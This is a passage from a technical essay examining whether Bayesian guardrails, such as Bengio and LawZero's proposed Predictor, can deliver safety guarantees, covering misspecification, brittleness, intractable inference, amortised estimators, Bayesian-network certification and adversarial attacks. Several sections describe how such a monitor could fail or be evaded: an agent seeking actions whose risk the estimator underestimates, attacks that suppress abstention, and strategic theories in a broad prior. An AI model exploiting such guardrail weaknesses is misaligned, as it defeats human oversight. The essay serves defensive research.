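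The noiseless points made the predictions worse. After 100 points, the average curve under the posterior was too wiggly and predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen used only the noisy points, for which the theories are correct, ordinary Bayesian inference did very well. An average of many curves that all pass close to (0, 0) can imitate noise that is small there and larger elsewhere, which no single theory on the list can do. Bayes' rule favours this mixture because the mixture gives the observed data a higher probability. Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrated the failure by experiment, and they say further study is needed to learn whether similar things happen with real data.

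Their remedy is a tempered posterior, which gives the data less weight:

tempered posterior of T ∝ P(D | T)^η · P(T).

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. SafeBayes, their method for choosing η from the data, picked about 0.4 in the curve experiment and predicted very well. But the best η depends on the unknown truth, and choosing it by Bayes' rule gives a value that is much too large.

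Tempering wouldn't help with the coin and the harm. An η of 0.4 reduces the expected log odds from 14.5 to 5.8, which still favors A by about 330 to one. Reaching the same confidence in the wrong theory would just take two and a half times as much data.

### Errors too small to notice

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) showed in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that, with finely measured data on a continuous scale, a model may not be close enough to the truth for reliable Bayesian inference even when nobody could tell the two apart.

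In one of their examples, someone estimates the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 after a single measurement of ½. The original model has a parameter θ, and a higher θ means a higher average. All values of θ are equally likely beforehand, and the posterior estimate of the average is ½. A second model alters the first in a tiny interval around ½, making measurements there a billion times less probable unless θ is at least 0.999. If the measurement is precise enough to fall inside that interval, only the highest values of θ plausibly explain it, and the estimate jumps to almost 1. Yet the two models give nearly the same probability to every event, because the interval can be made as narrow as one likes.

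Building the altered model requires knowing where the measurement will fall. Owhadi and colleagues reply that in this kind of sensitivity analysis the worst case always depends on the data, but they accept that such an analysis isn't the only measure of robustness. Their longer paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), proves that a model can match any finite number of features of the true distribution exactly and still make the largest possible error.

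Bayesian inference is robust when there are only finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin. But the warning also applies to fine-grained approximations of continuous systems. There are only finitely many texts of a given length, but this may not protect a system that learns from text, because a large collection of texts may behave more like one of these approximations than like a coin.

A simpler example from Owhadi and colleagues is closer to the problem of rare harm. Suppose someone fits a bell curve to data and gets the mean and standard deviation exactly right. The bell curve gives a result at least six standard deviations from the mean a probability of about 2 in a billion. Another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation could give it a probability of 1 in 36, about 14 million times as high. A moderate sample would reveal a difference this large. But the true distribution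 might look like a bell curve in the middle and have somewhat fatter tails, which could be hard to detect before the rare event happens.

### Whether anyone can check the assumption

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that checking realizability restates the safety problem. One would have to show that some theory in the set describes the world correctly wherever harm is concerned. But anyone who could show this would already have established that the system's model of the world is adequate, which the bound was supposed to make unnecessary. (The forum LessWrong automatically rejected this essay under its ban on text written with language models, so it has little authority, but the argument deserves an answer.)

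A set of theories can contain the right one even if nobody knows which it is, and the charge overlooks this. The set of all six-digit numbers, for example, contains the code to any six-digit safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* defends realizability this way. It allows theories of any length, written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, and argues that every known scientific model can be expressed in these forms. If some program correctly describes the relevant part of the world, the set contains it.

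However, a larger set of hypotheses has the drawback described earlier. The true theory can have such a small prior that a shortlist long enough to include it makes almost every action look dangerous.

So the charge is right in a modified form. The set of all programs plausibly contains the truth, but the bound also needs a usefully high lower limit on the truth's prior probability, and nobody knows how to establish one for the open world. Bengio and colleagues list bounds that need only partial explanations among their open problems. Such bounds could remove the need for a single correct model of everything.

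### Theories that contain strategic agents

A very large set of theories may also contain dangerous ones. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this worry in a 2016 essay, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, about priors that cover all computer programs but favour short ones.

A short program can describe a universe with simple laws and run it until intelligent beings evolve. These beings might work out that reasoners elsewhere trust short programs. They could then arrange for some easily described part of their universe to display exactly the data that such a reasoner sees. The program "run this universe and read off that part" would be a theory of the reasoner's data. It would predict correctly for as long as the beings wanted, and then make whatever false prediction served their purposes.

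The true theory needs the laws of physics plus extra bits to specify where in the universe the reasoner's data come from. The beings can work out which data are worth imitating, so their program may not need all of those bits. If it is ten bits shorter, its prior is about a thousand times as high. While both theories predict the same data, evidence can't change that ratio, and the true theory's posterior can't exceed about 0.001. A guardrail that averages over theories would then mostly follow the beings' prediction that an action is safe.

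The shortlist offers some protection, because adding theories to it can never lower its highest harm estimate. But this protection depends on the true theory being on the list too, and with α = 0.005 it wouldn't be. The beings could also stop the system from acting by predicting harm from every action.

The scenario is speculative. Nobody has compared the program lengths, and a trained network may not come close to such a prior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* raises the possibility of "a hidden strategic actor" in the posterior and argues that sustained harm would still require a rare pattern of errors. That argument works only for departures from the posterior. If the posterior itself gives the strategic theory a high probability, a Predictor that makes no errors will reproduce that theory's forecasts. The paper also suggests that, under a broad prior, mechanisms able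 to sustain serious harm should occupy only a small part of the space of models. Christiano's argument is a reason to doubt this, because a prior that favours short programs can give a lot of weight to a single program.

### When the records of harm are wrong

The theory that describes harm correctly may not be the theory that generates the data, because the data contain only records of harm. Even perfect records fit a theory about real harm and a theory about recorded harm equally well, as explained in the section on the harm bounds. Bengio and colleagues add that after a recording failure, the theory about real harm loses probability on average, perhaps dramatically.

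Suppose a chemical plant's leak detector stops working at high temperatures. The reactor overheats and leaks, but the log shows no leak. If the theory about real harm gave that entry a probability of 0.01 and the theory about records gave it 0.99, the odds shift by a factor of 99 toward the theory about records. If the two theories started out equally probable, two such incidents reduce the posterior of the theory about real harm to about 0.0001, and a guardrail with α = 0.005 ignores it.

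The analysis by Bengio and colleagues therefore covers only the time before the first failure. It does not cover a detector that was faulty from the start.

LawZero's practice of separating claims from facts helps if the dataset records only that the log showed no leak. A theory in which the reactor leaked and the detector failed can then explain the entry. But a theory that describes only the detector predicts the same log, so the log alone will never favour the theory that includes the leak. Entering "there was no leak" as a fact would be worse, because the formal argument in the July paper assumes that everything entered as a fact is true. If the true theory gives a false entry a probability of zero, Bayes' rule permanently eliminates that theory. The paper says to expect occasional errors in the dataset, and recommends quality checks and more frequent refusals to answer.

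### Sets of probabilities

An alternative to adding more theories is to let each theory specify less. A partial theory could put the probability of harm at 0.001 without specifying the probability of heads. Mathematically, it is the set of all probability distributions with that risk of harm, whatever they imply about the coin. The true distribution belongs to this set, and no sequence of flips can contradict the theory. Theory B lost only because it also had to specify a probability of heads.

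Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed this idea into a theory of learning and decision-making called infra-Bayesianism, which they began publishing in 2020. They did so partly because an agent is a small part of the world and can't contain a complete theory of the whole. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of probability distributions and chooses the plan whose worst expected result across the set is best. If the true distribution is in the set, the plan's real expected result is at least as good as that worst one. The robot's safety proof used a simple set of this kind, with every slipping probability from 0 to 0.02.

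This weakens realizability but doesn't remove it, because the truth must still belong to one of the sets. The sets must also be narrow enough to limit the probability of harm. If a partial theory allows that probability to be 1, an agent that plans for the worst case has no reason to consider any action safe. Working with sets also takes more computation than working with single distributions, and the existing results are mostly about idealised agents.

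Owhadi and colleagues show how widely answers can vary when one applies Bayes' rule separately to every prior in a large set. They consider an unknown distribution of a quantity between 0 and 1 and allow every prior under which the distribution's mean is expected to be 3/8. Before any data arrive, the highest estimate of the probability that the quantity is at least 3/4 is 1/2. After sufficiently precise measurements, the highest estimate is 1, whatever the measurements show.

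Restricting the theories helps only if it also limits how much can be learned from the data. If every theory must give the observed data the same probability, the highest estimate stays at ½, but nobody learns anything. If these probabilities may differ from a reference value by up to a factor of 2 in either direction, the highest estimate is 0.8, and for a factor of 10 it is 0.99. Infra-Bayesianism updates its sets differently, by also tracking how the agent would have fared if the data had been different. This keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan, but somebody still has to choose sets narrow enough to permit useful actions and wide enough to contain the truth.

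## Whether the posterior can be computed and its approximation checked

Even if the true theory is on the list with a usefully high prior, the posterior still has to be computed. Bengio's proposal uses a neural network to do this. That network is as opaque as any other, and the guarantee depends on the probabilities it computes being accurate.

### A logic puzzle inside Bayes' rule

Bayesian networks are a standard way to write down a probability distribution over many variables, and they are not neural networks. Each variable depends directly on a few others, and a table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of the others' values. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard.

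The 3-SAT formula used earlier shows why. A fair coin flip sets each of A, B, C and D to true or false. Each clause has its own variable, and another variable, F, is true when all the clauses are true. Ten of the 16 equally likely outcomes satisfy the formula, so P(F) = 10/16. With n coins, P(F) is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so anyone who can compute it exactly can count the solutions. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that exact inference is #P-complete.

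Approximate answers might seem good enough, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating conditional probabilities is NP-hard too. A small addition to the example shows how conditioning causes the trouble. Flip a fifth coin, Z, and let E be true in two cases:

- Z is true and the formula is true;
- Z is false and all the other coins are true.

The second case covers exactly one outcome. If the formula has s solutions, then

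P(Z | E) = s/(s + 1).

This is 10/11 in the example. It is 0 if a formula has no solution and at least ½ if it has one, so an estimate with an error below ¼ would show whether a solution exists.

A few dozen random samples usually estimate P(F) to within ¼. Conditioning on E means discarding every sample in which E is false. For a formula with 100 variables and a single solution, E is true in about one in 10³⁰ samples. A guardrail has a similar problem because it conditions on everything the system has observed, and any particular long record is extremely improbable in advance.

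These are worst-case results, like the ones about verifying neural networks. If the dependencies form a tree, exact inference takes time proportional to the size of the Bayesian network. But a prior over all computer programs makes inference even harder than in these worst cases, because no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program will ever produce the data.

### Training a network to estimate the posterior

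Amortised inference trades a long calculation for each question for one long training run. In a simple version, the developer repeatedly draws a theory from the prior, lets it generate data, and trains a network to identify the theory from the data. The loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the network gives to the theory actually drawn. For given data D, the average loss is

−Σ P(T | D) · ln q(T | D),

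which is smallest when q equals the posterior.

In the engineer's example, a perfectly trained network given one bad advisory returns a posterior probability of 0.53 for the worse theory, because that theory produces 53 per cent of the simulated bad advisories. After training, each answer takes a single run of the network. LawZero's Predictor has a different training objective, but it is also a network that estimates posteriors.

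Bengio and colleagues cite successes with causal graphs and language models as signs that this is feasible. They also acknowledge that their stronger bound needs both the posterior and the shortlist of plausible theories, which they consider much harder to approximate. One reason is that the shortlist must include improbable theories, and a theory with a posterior probability of one in a million will hardly ever appear in a sample of a thousand.

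A low average loss can also hide a dangerous error. Suppose certain data arise once in a million simulations, and the correct posterior for a harmful theory given those data is 0.5, but the network returns 0.001. The error adds about 2.8 nats to the loss in that case but only 0.0000028 nats to the average. Developers would not notice it in the training curve, but an agent that benefits from underestimated risks might find it.

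Bengio and colleagues list this danger among their open problems and add that outsiders can attack such networks too. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes a single pass through a network as potentially incoherent and brittle on unfamiliar inputs. A safety margin, abstention and training for consistency are partial remedies.

The arithmetic of the margin is easy if somebody can bound the estimator's errors. LawZero's guardrail acts on the difference between two log-odds of harm, so if each estimate is within η of its correct value, the difference is within 2η of its own. To keep the true increase below α, the guardrail should release an answer only if

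estimated increase < α − 2η.

For α = 0.1 and η = 0.04, the limit falls to 0.02. An η of 0.04 already requires the network to estimate a true probability of 0.001 as between about 0.00096 and 0.00104. If η is 0.05 or more, the guardrail has to withhold even answers that seem to make no difference. Without a proven η, nobody knows how large to make the margin.

Abstaining, or withholding the answer, helps when the network's estimate of harm shows the danger, but an attack that lowers this estimate also stops the guardrail from abstaining.

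Consistency training makes such attacks harder, because an attacker has to distort several related answers together. But consistent answers can all be wrong. Suppose a network puts the probability of a leak at 0.001, and the probability of injury at 0.5 if there is a leak and 0 if there isn't. An estimate of 0.0005 for injury is then consistent with its other answers. But if the correct probability of a leak is 0.1, the injury estimate is a hundred times too low.

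The July paper's more fundamental reply is that the data and the prior fix the correct posterior for every question, including questions about situations that have never occurred. Developers can therefore improve the estimates with more computing power instead of waiting for new observations. This is an advantage over an ordinary classifier, which has no such target for unfamiliar inputs. Nobody yet knows how much computing power would be enough for the questions about harm.

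### Proofs about distributions over weights

Researchers have more experience with Bayesian neural networks, in which the competing theories are settings of the weights. They cannot compute the exact posterior over the weights, so they approximate it in one of two main ways. Variational inference fits a simple distribution, often an independent bell curve for each weight. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws a collection of weight settings that would represent the posterior exactly if the method ran forever.

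Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, extended the familiar specification x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y to these networks. They ask how probable it is that a network drawn from the posterior meets the specification. Their method is as follows:

1. Draw a weight setting and put a box around it, with a range for every weight.
2. Use interval or linear bounds to enclose the outputs for all inputs in X and all weights in the box.
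3. If the enclosed outputs all lie in Y, count the box as safe.
4. Add up the posterior probabilities of the safe boxes, correcting for any overlap.

Adding the probabilities of the boxes, or ranges of weights, shown to be safe gives a lower bound on the probability that the network is safe. Suppose a network has one weight, y = w·x, where w is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, x lies between 1 and 2, and safety requires y ≤ 3. For weights from 0.6 to 1.4, y is at most 2.8, so this box is safe and contributes 95.4 per cent. Weights from 1.4 to 1.5 are also safe and add 1.7 per cent. Weights below 0.6 add the last 2.3 per cent, which brings the total to the exact answer, 99.4 per cent.

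A similar calculation applies to the decision based on the whole posterior. It multiplies the worst output in each box by the box's probability and assumes the worst possible output everywhere outside the boxes.

Wicker and colleagues applied the method to 40 networks for horizontal collision avoidance, each with one hidden layer of 125 units. They divided all possible encounters into 1.8 million cells and asked whether the network gives the right advisory throughout each cell. They count a cell as safe if at least 98 per cent of the posterior meets the specification, and they report that about 74 per cent of the cells are safe. In about 21 per cent of the cells, less than 5 per cent of the posterior meets it. The share of safe cells was lowest for strong turns, at about 55 per cent, perhaps because the training data contained fewer examples of such turns.

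These figures are hard to reconcile with the method as described. Each proof used five boxes that extend 2.5 standard deviations in both directions. Such a box contains at most 98.76 per cent of the bell curve for a single weight. For 5,000 independent weights, roughly the number Wicker and colleagues give, it contains at most 0.9876⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the posterior, and all five boxes together contain less than 10⁻²⁶. A box containing 98 per cent of the posterior would have to extend about 4.6 standard deviations in both directions for every weight, which would make the bounds on the output much looser. Somebody should reproduce the results before anyone relies on them.

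The same doubt applies to Wicker and colleagues' largest example, a classifier with 471,000 parameters that tells two German traffic signs apart. They report certificates for 53.8 per cent of 250 images, for changes of up to 2/255. To get any certificates, they had to train for robustness, which reduced the accuracy from 98 to 72 per cent. For 398 of 400 images of random noise, they also report certificates of uncertainty, meaning that no small change could make the network confident.

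HMC avoids the problem with the boxes because it approximates the posterior with a finite list of weight settings, and a verifier can treat each one as an ordinary network. Either way, the proof is about the approximate posterior and can't show that this approximation resembles the exact posterior.

Bayesian networks are also harder to certify than ordinary networks of the same size, because the weights vary as well as the inputs. Wicker and colleagues say that the computation required grows with the square of the number of neurons. Wicker's thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), reports up to 50 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of 1/255. The best ordinary networks described earlier reach 65 per cent for changes twice as large.

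### Control over unlimited time

A controller acts repeatedly, so even a tiny probability of a bad action matters. If a Bayesian controller's weights follow a normal distribution, whose density is never zero, the controller will usually have some chance of producing almost any action. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, conclude that these controllers are usually unsafe by default. To make them safe, they reject any sampled weights outside a box around the average weights and prove that every controller in the box is safe.

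The proof needs an invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave in one step under any permitted controller. The system therefore stays in the set forever, even if the controller draws new weights at every step.

A second, ordinary neural network learns to mark out this set. A verifier searches for a state that violates one of the three properties. Each violation becomes a training example, and the search repeats until the verifier proves that no violations remain. Lechner and colleagues then enlarge the box and try again.

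They tested controllers with 16 hidden neurons on three tasks. The table gives the largest box they could prove safe, in standard deviations on either side of the average.

| Task | Later layers Bayesian | All layers Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an unstable linear system near its target | 2 | 0.5 |
| Keep a pendulum upright | 2 | 1.5 |
| Avoid an approaching intruder | 2 | 1.5 |

Each of these proofs took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes. Without retraining on the violations, the method succeeded in only one of the six cases, with a box of just 0.2 standard deviations.

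The guarantee is strong, but it applies to a different controller from the one Bayesian training produced. The pendulum controller has 65 weights and biases. If these are independent under the posterior, a box extending 1.5 standard deviations either side of each mean contains only about one in 11,000 samples from the original posterior. Bayesian training supplied the starting point, but the safety comes from discarding nearly all of the posterior and verifying what is left. The proof also assumes the equations of motion are correct.

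### Whether Bayesian networks resist attacks better

There is a good theoretical reason to hope that Bayesian neural networks are more robust to adversarial attacks. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) argues that, with unlimited data, the gradients of the different networks in the posterior cancel out, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. Its experiments seemed to confirm this, and *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lists several other studies that observed greater robustness.

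*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the published code and found errors in the attacks. Some programs applied the final conversion to probabilities twice. In others, very large numbers made the computed gradients zero, so the attacks failed for numerical reasons. For HMC on handwritten digits, the earlier work had reported 97 per cent accuracy under a standard repeated attack. Correcting the errors reduced this to 2.19 per cent. Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theory for unlimited data, but they see no support for it in these experiments.

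They then trained their own networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks with the same four-layer design.

| Training | Digits | Digits under attack | Clothing | Clothing under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26 | 0.57 | 92.33 | 6.73 |
| Dropout, a cheap approximation | 99.39 | 0.52 | 93.04 | 5.37 |
| Variational inference over weights | 99.21 | 0.64 | 92.58 | 5.50 |
| Variational inference over functions | 99.27 | 0.60 | 92.58 | 5.45 |
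| Ordinary | 99.34 | 1.10 | 92.27 | 8.02 |

Guessing would give 10 per cent. The attacks allow large changes, but Feng and colleagues found no significant difference with smaller changes either. The main contrary evidence is in Wicker's thesis, where a Bayesian digit classifier had significantly better certifiable robustness than the same network after ordinary training.

A guardrail could tolerate wrong answers if its uncertainty estimates reliably flagged them, so the tests of uncertainty are more relevant to LawZero's design. Feng and colleagues mixed attacked images with normal ones and had each network reject the images with the most uncertain predictions. They measured average accuracy over all rejection rates, on a scale where random rejection scores about 50 per cent and the worst possible score is 12.5. Under an attack designed to lower uncertainty as well as accuracy, the approximations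 that need less computation than HMC scored between 18 and 29 per cent, because they tended to reject the normal images first. HMC scored 60 per cent on digits and 41 on clothing.

So uncertainty estimates were hardest to manipulate in the method closest to the exact posterior, but even that method was not robust enough for a guardrail. LawZero's Predictor is a different kind of system, so these figures don't establish how robust it is. They do show that uncertainty estimates based on Bayes' rule need protection from attack like any other output.

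### How close the approximations come

In 2021 Pavel Izmailov and colleagues used hundreds of specialised chips to run HMC on modern image classifiers and study their posteriors. HMC did better than ordinary training on normal test images. Methods that need less computation gave noticeably different predictions from HMC. A simple ensemble of separately trained networks matched HMC's predictions more closely than standard variational inference did, although nobody had designed ensembles to approximate a posterior.

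The HMC networks did surprisingly badly on corrupted images. A follow-up by the same group explained part of this. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every training image. The weights attached to it never affect the loss, so their posterior stays as wide as their prior. When noise brightens the pixel, these essentially random weights distort the prediction. Ordinary training usually shrinks such weights towards zero. A more accurate posterior can therefore make a system less reliable on unfamiliar inputs if the prior is poor.

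Scale remains the main obstacle. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is limited in practice to models with a few hundred thousand parameters, less than a millionth of the size of the largest language models. For larger models, there is no near-exact posterior to check an approximation against.

### Models with exact answers

Probabilistic circuits avoid approximate inference. A circuit represents a probability distribution as a network of sums and products. To make the circuit easy to compute with, each product must multiply parts that share no variables, and each sum must add parts that involve the same variables.

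Here is a tiny circuit for a chemical plant, with one product for normal running and one for overheating:

P(leak, alarm) = 0.9 · N(leak) · N(alarm) + 0.1 · O(leak) · O(alarm).

In normal running, a leak has probability 0.01 and an alarm 0.05. During overheating, the figures are 0.5 and 0.9. To get the probability of an alarm whether or not there is a leak, replace both leak terms with 1:

P(alarm) = 0.9 × 1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.135.

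The probability of a leak and an alarm together is

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.04545.

Dividing gives P(leak | alarm) = 0.34, which is exact for this model. Each calculation goes through the circuit once, so its running time is proportional to the circuit's size. In a circuit with 1,000 yes-or-no variables, the same method replaces a sum over up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases.

This doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, because a circuit for a difficult logic puzzle may have to be exponentially large. Even in a small circuit, where averages are easy to compute, finding the most probable setting of all the variables is NP-hard unless the circuit obeys a further rule. This is a problem for a guardrail that has to search for the worst plausible theory. And if a circuit leaves out a cause of leaks, its answers will be wrong even though it computes them exactly.

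Circuits also fit complicated data less well than neural networks do. In 2023 Xuejie Liu, Anji Liu and colleagues reported 4.06 bits per value for a circuit on small ImageNet pictures, where lower is better. That was 0.34 bits worse than a diffusion model. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the difference adds up to over 1,000 bits per picture. This means the diffusion model gives a typical picture a probability more than 10³⁰⁰ times as high as the circuit does.

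Researchers have used circuits to steer language models. The circuit estimates whether the text so far can still lead to a sentence that meets some requirement, such as containing certain words, while the language model keeps the text fluent. A guardrail could work the same way if the relevant harms depended on few enough variables for a circuit to describe them.

### What would settle the question

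The decisive result would be a trained estimator with a verified bound on its error for questions about harm. A first test could use a problem whose exact posterior is available, such as the exploding bandit with its 1,024 hidden lists, or a probabilistic circuit. Researchers would train a network to estimate the risk, and a verifier would try to prove that the network's log-odds are within η of the correct values for every question in a stated set. The researchers would then train an agent to look for actions whose risk the network underestimates.

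If η stayed below α/2 and the agent found no loophole, the guardrail could use the margin calculated above and still approve useful actions. A loophole inside the stated set would mean the proof or the software was wrong, while one outside it would mean the set was too narrow.

The harder test is to do this for larger networks and for problems whose exact posterior nobody can compute. The verifier would then need proven upper and lower bounds on the posterior as well as on the network's output. If these proofs fail at the same network sizes as verification of ordinary networks, the probabilistic design will only have moved the difficulty into the estimator.
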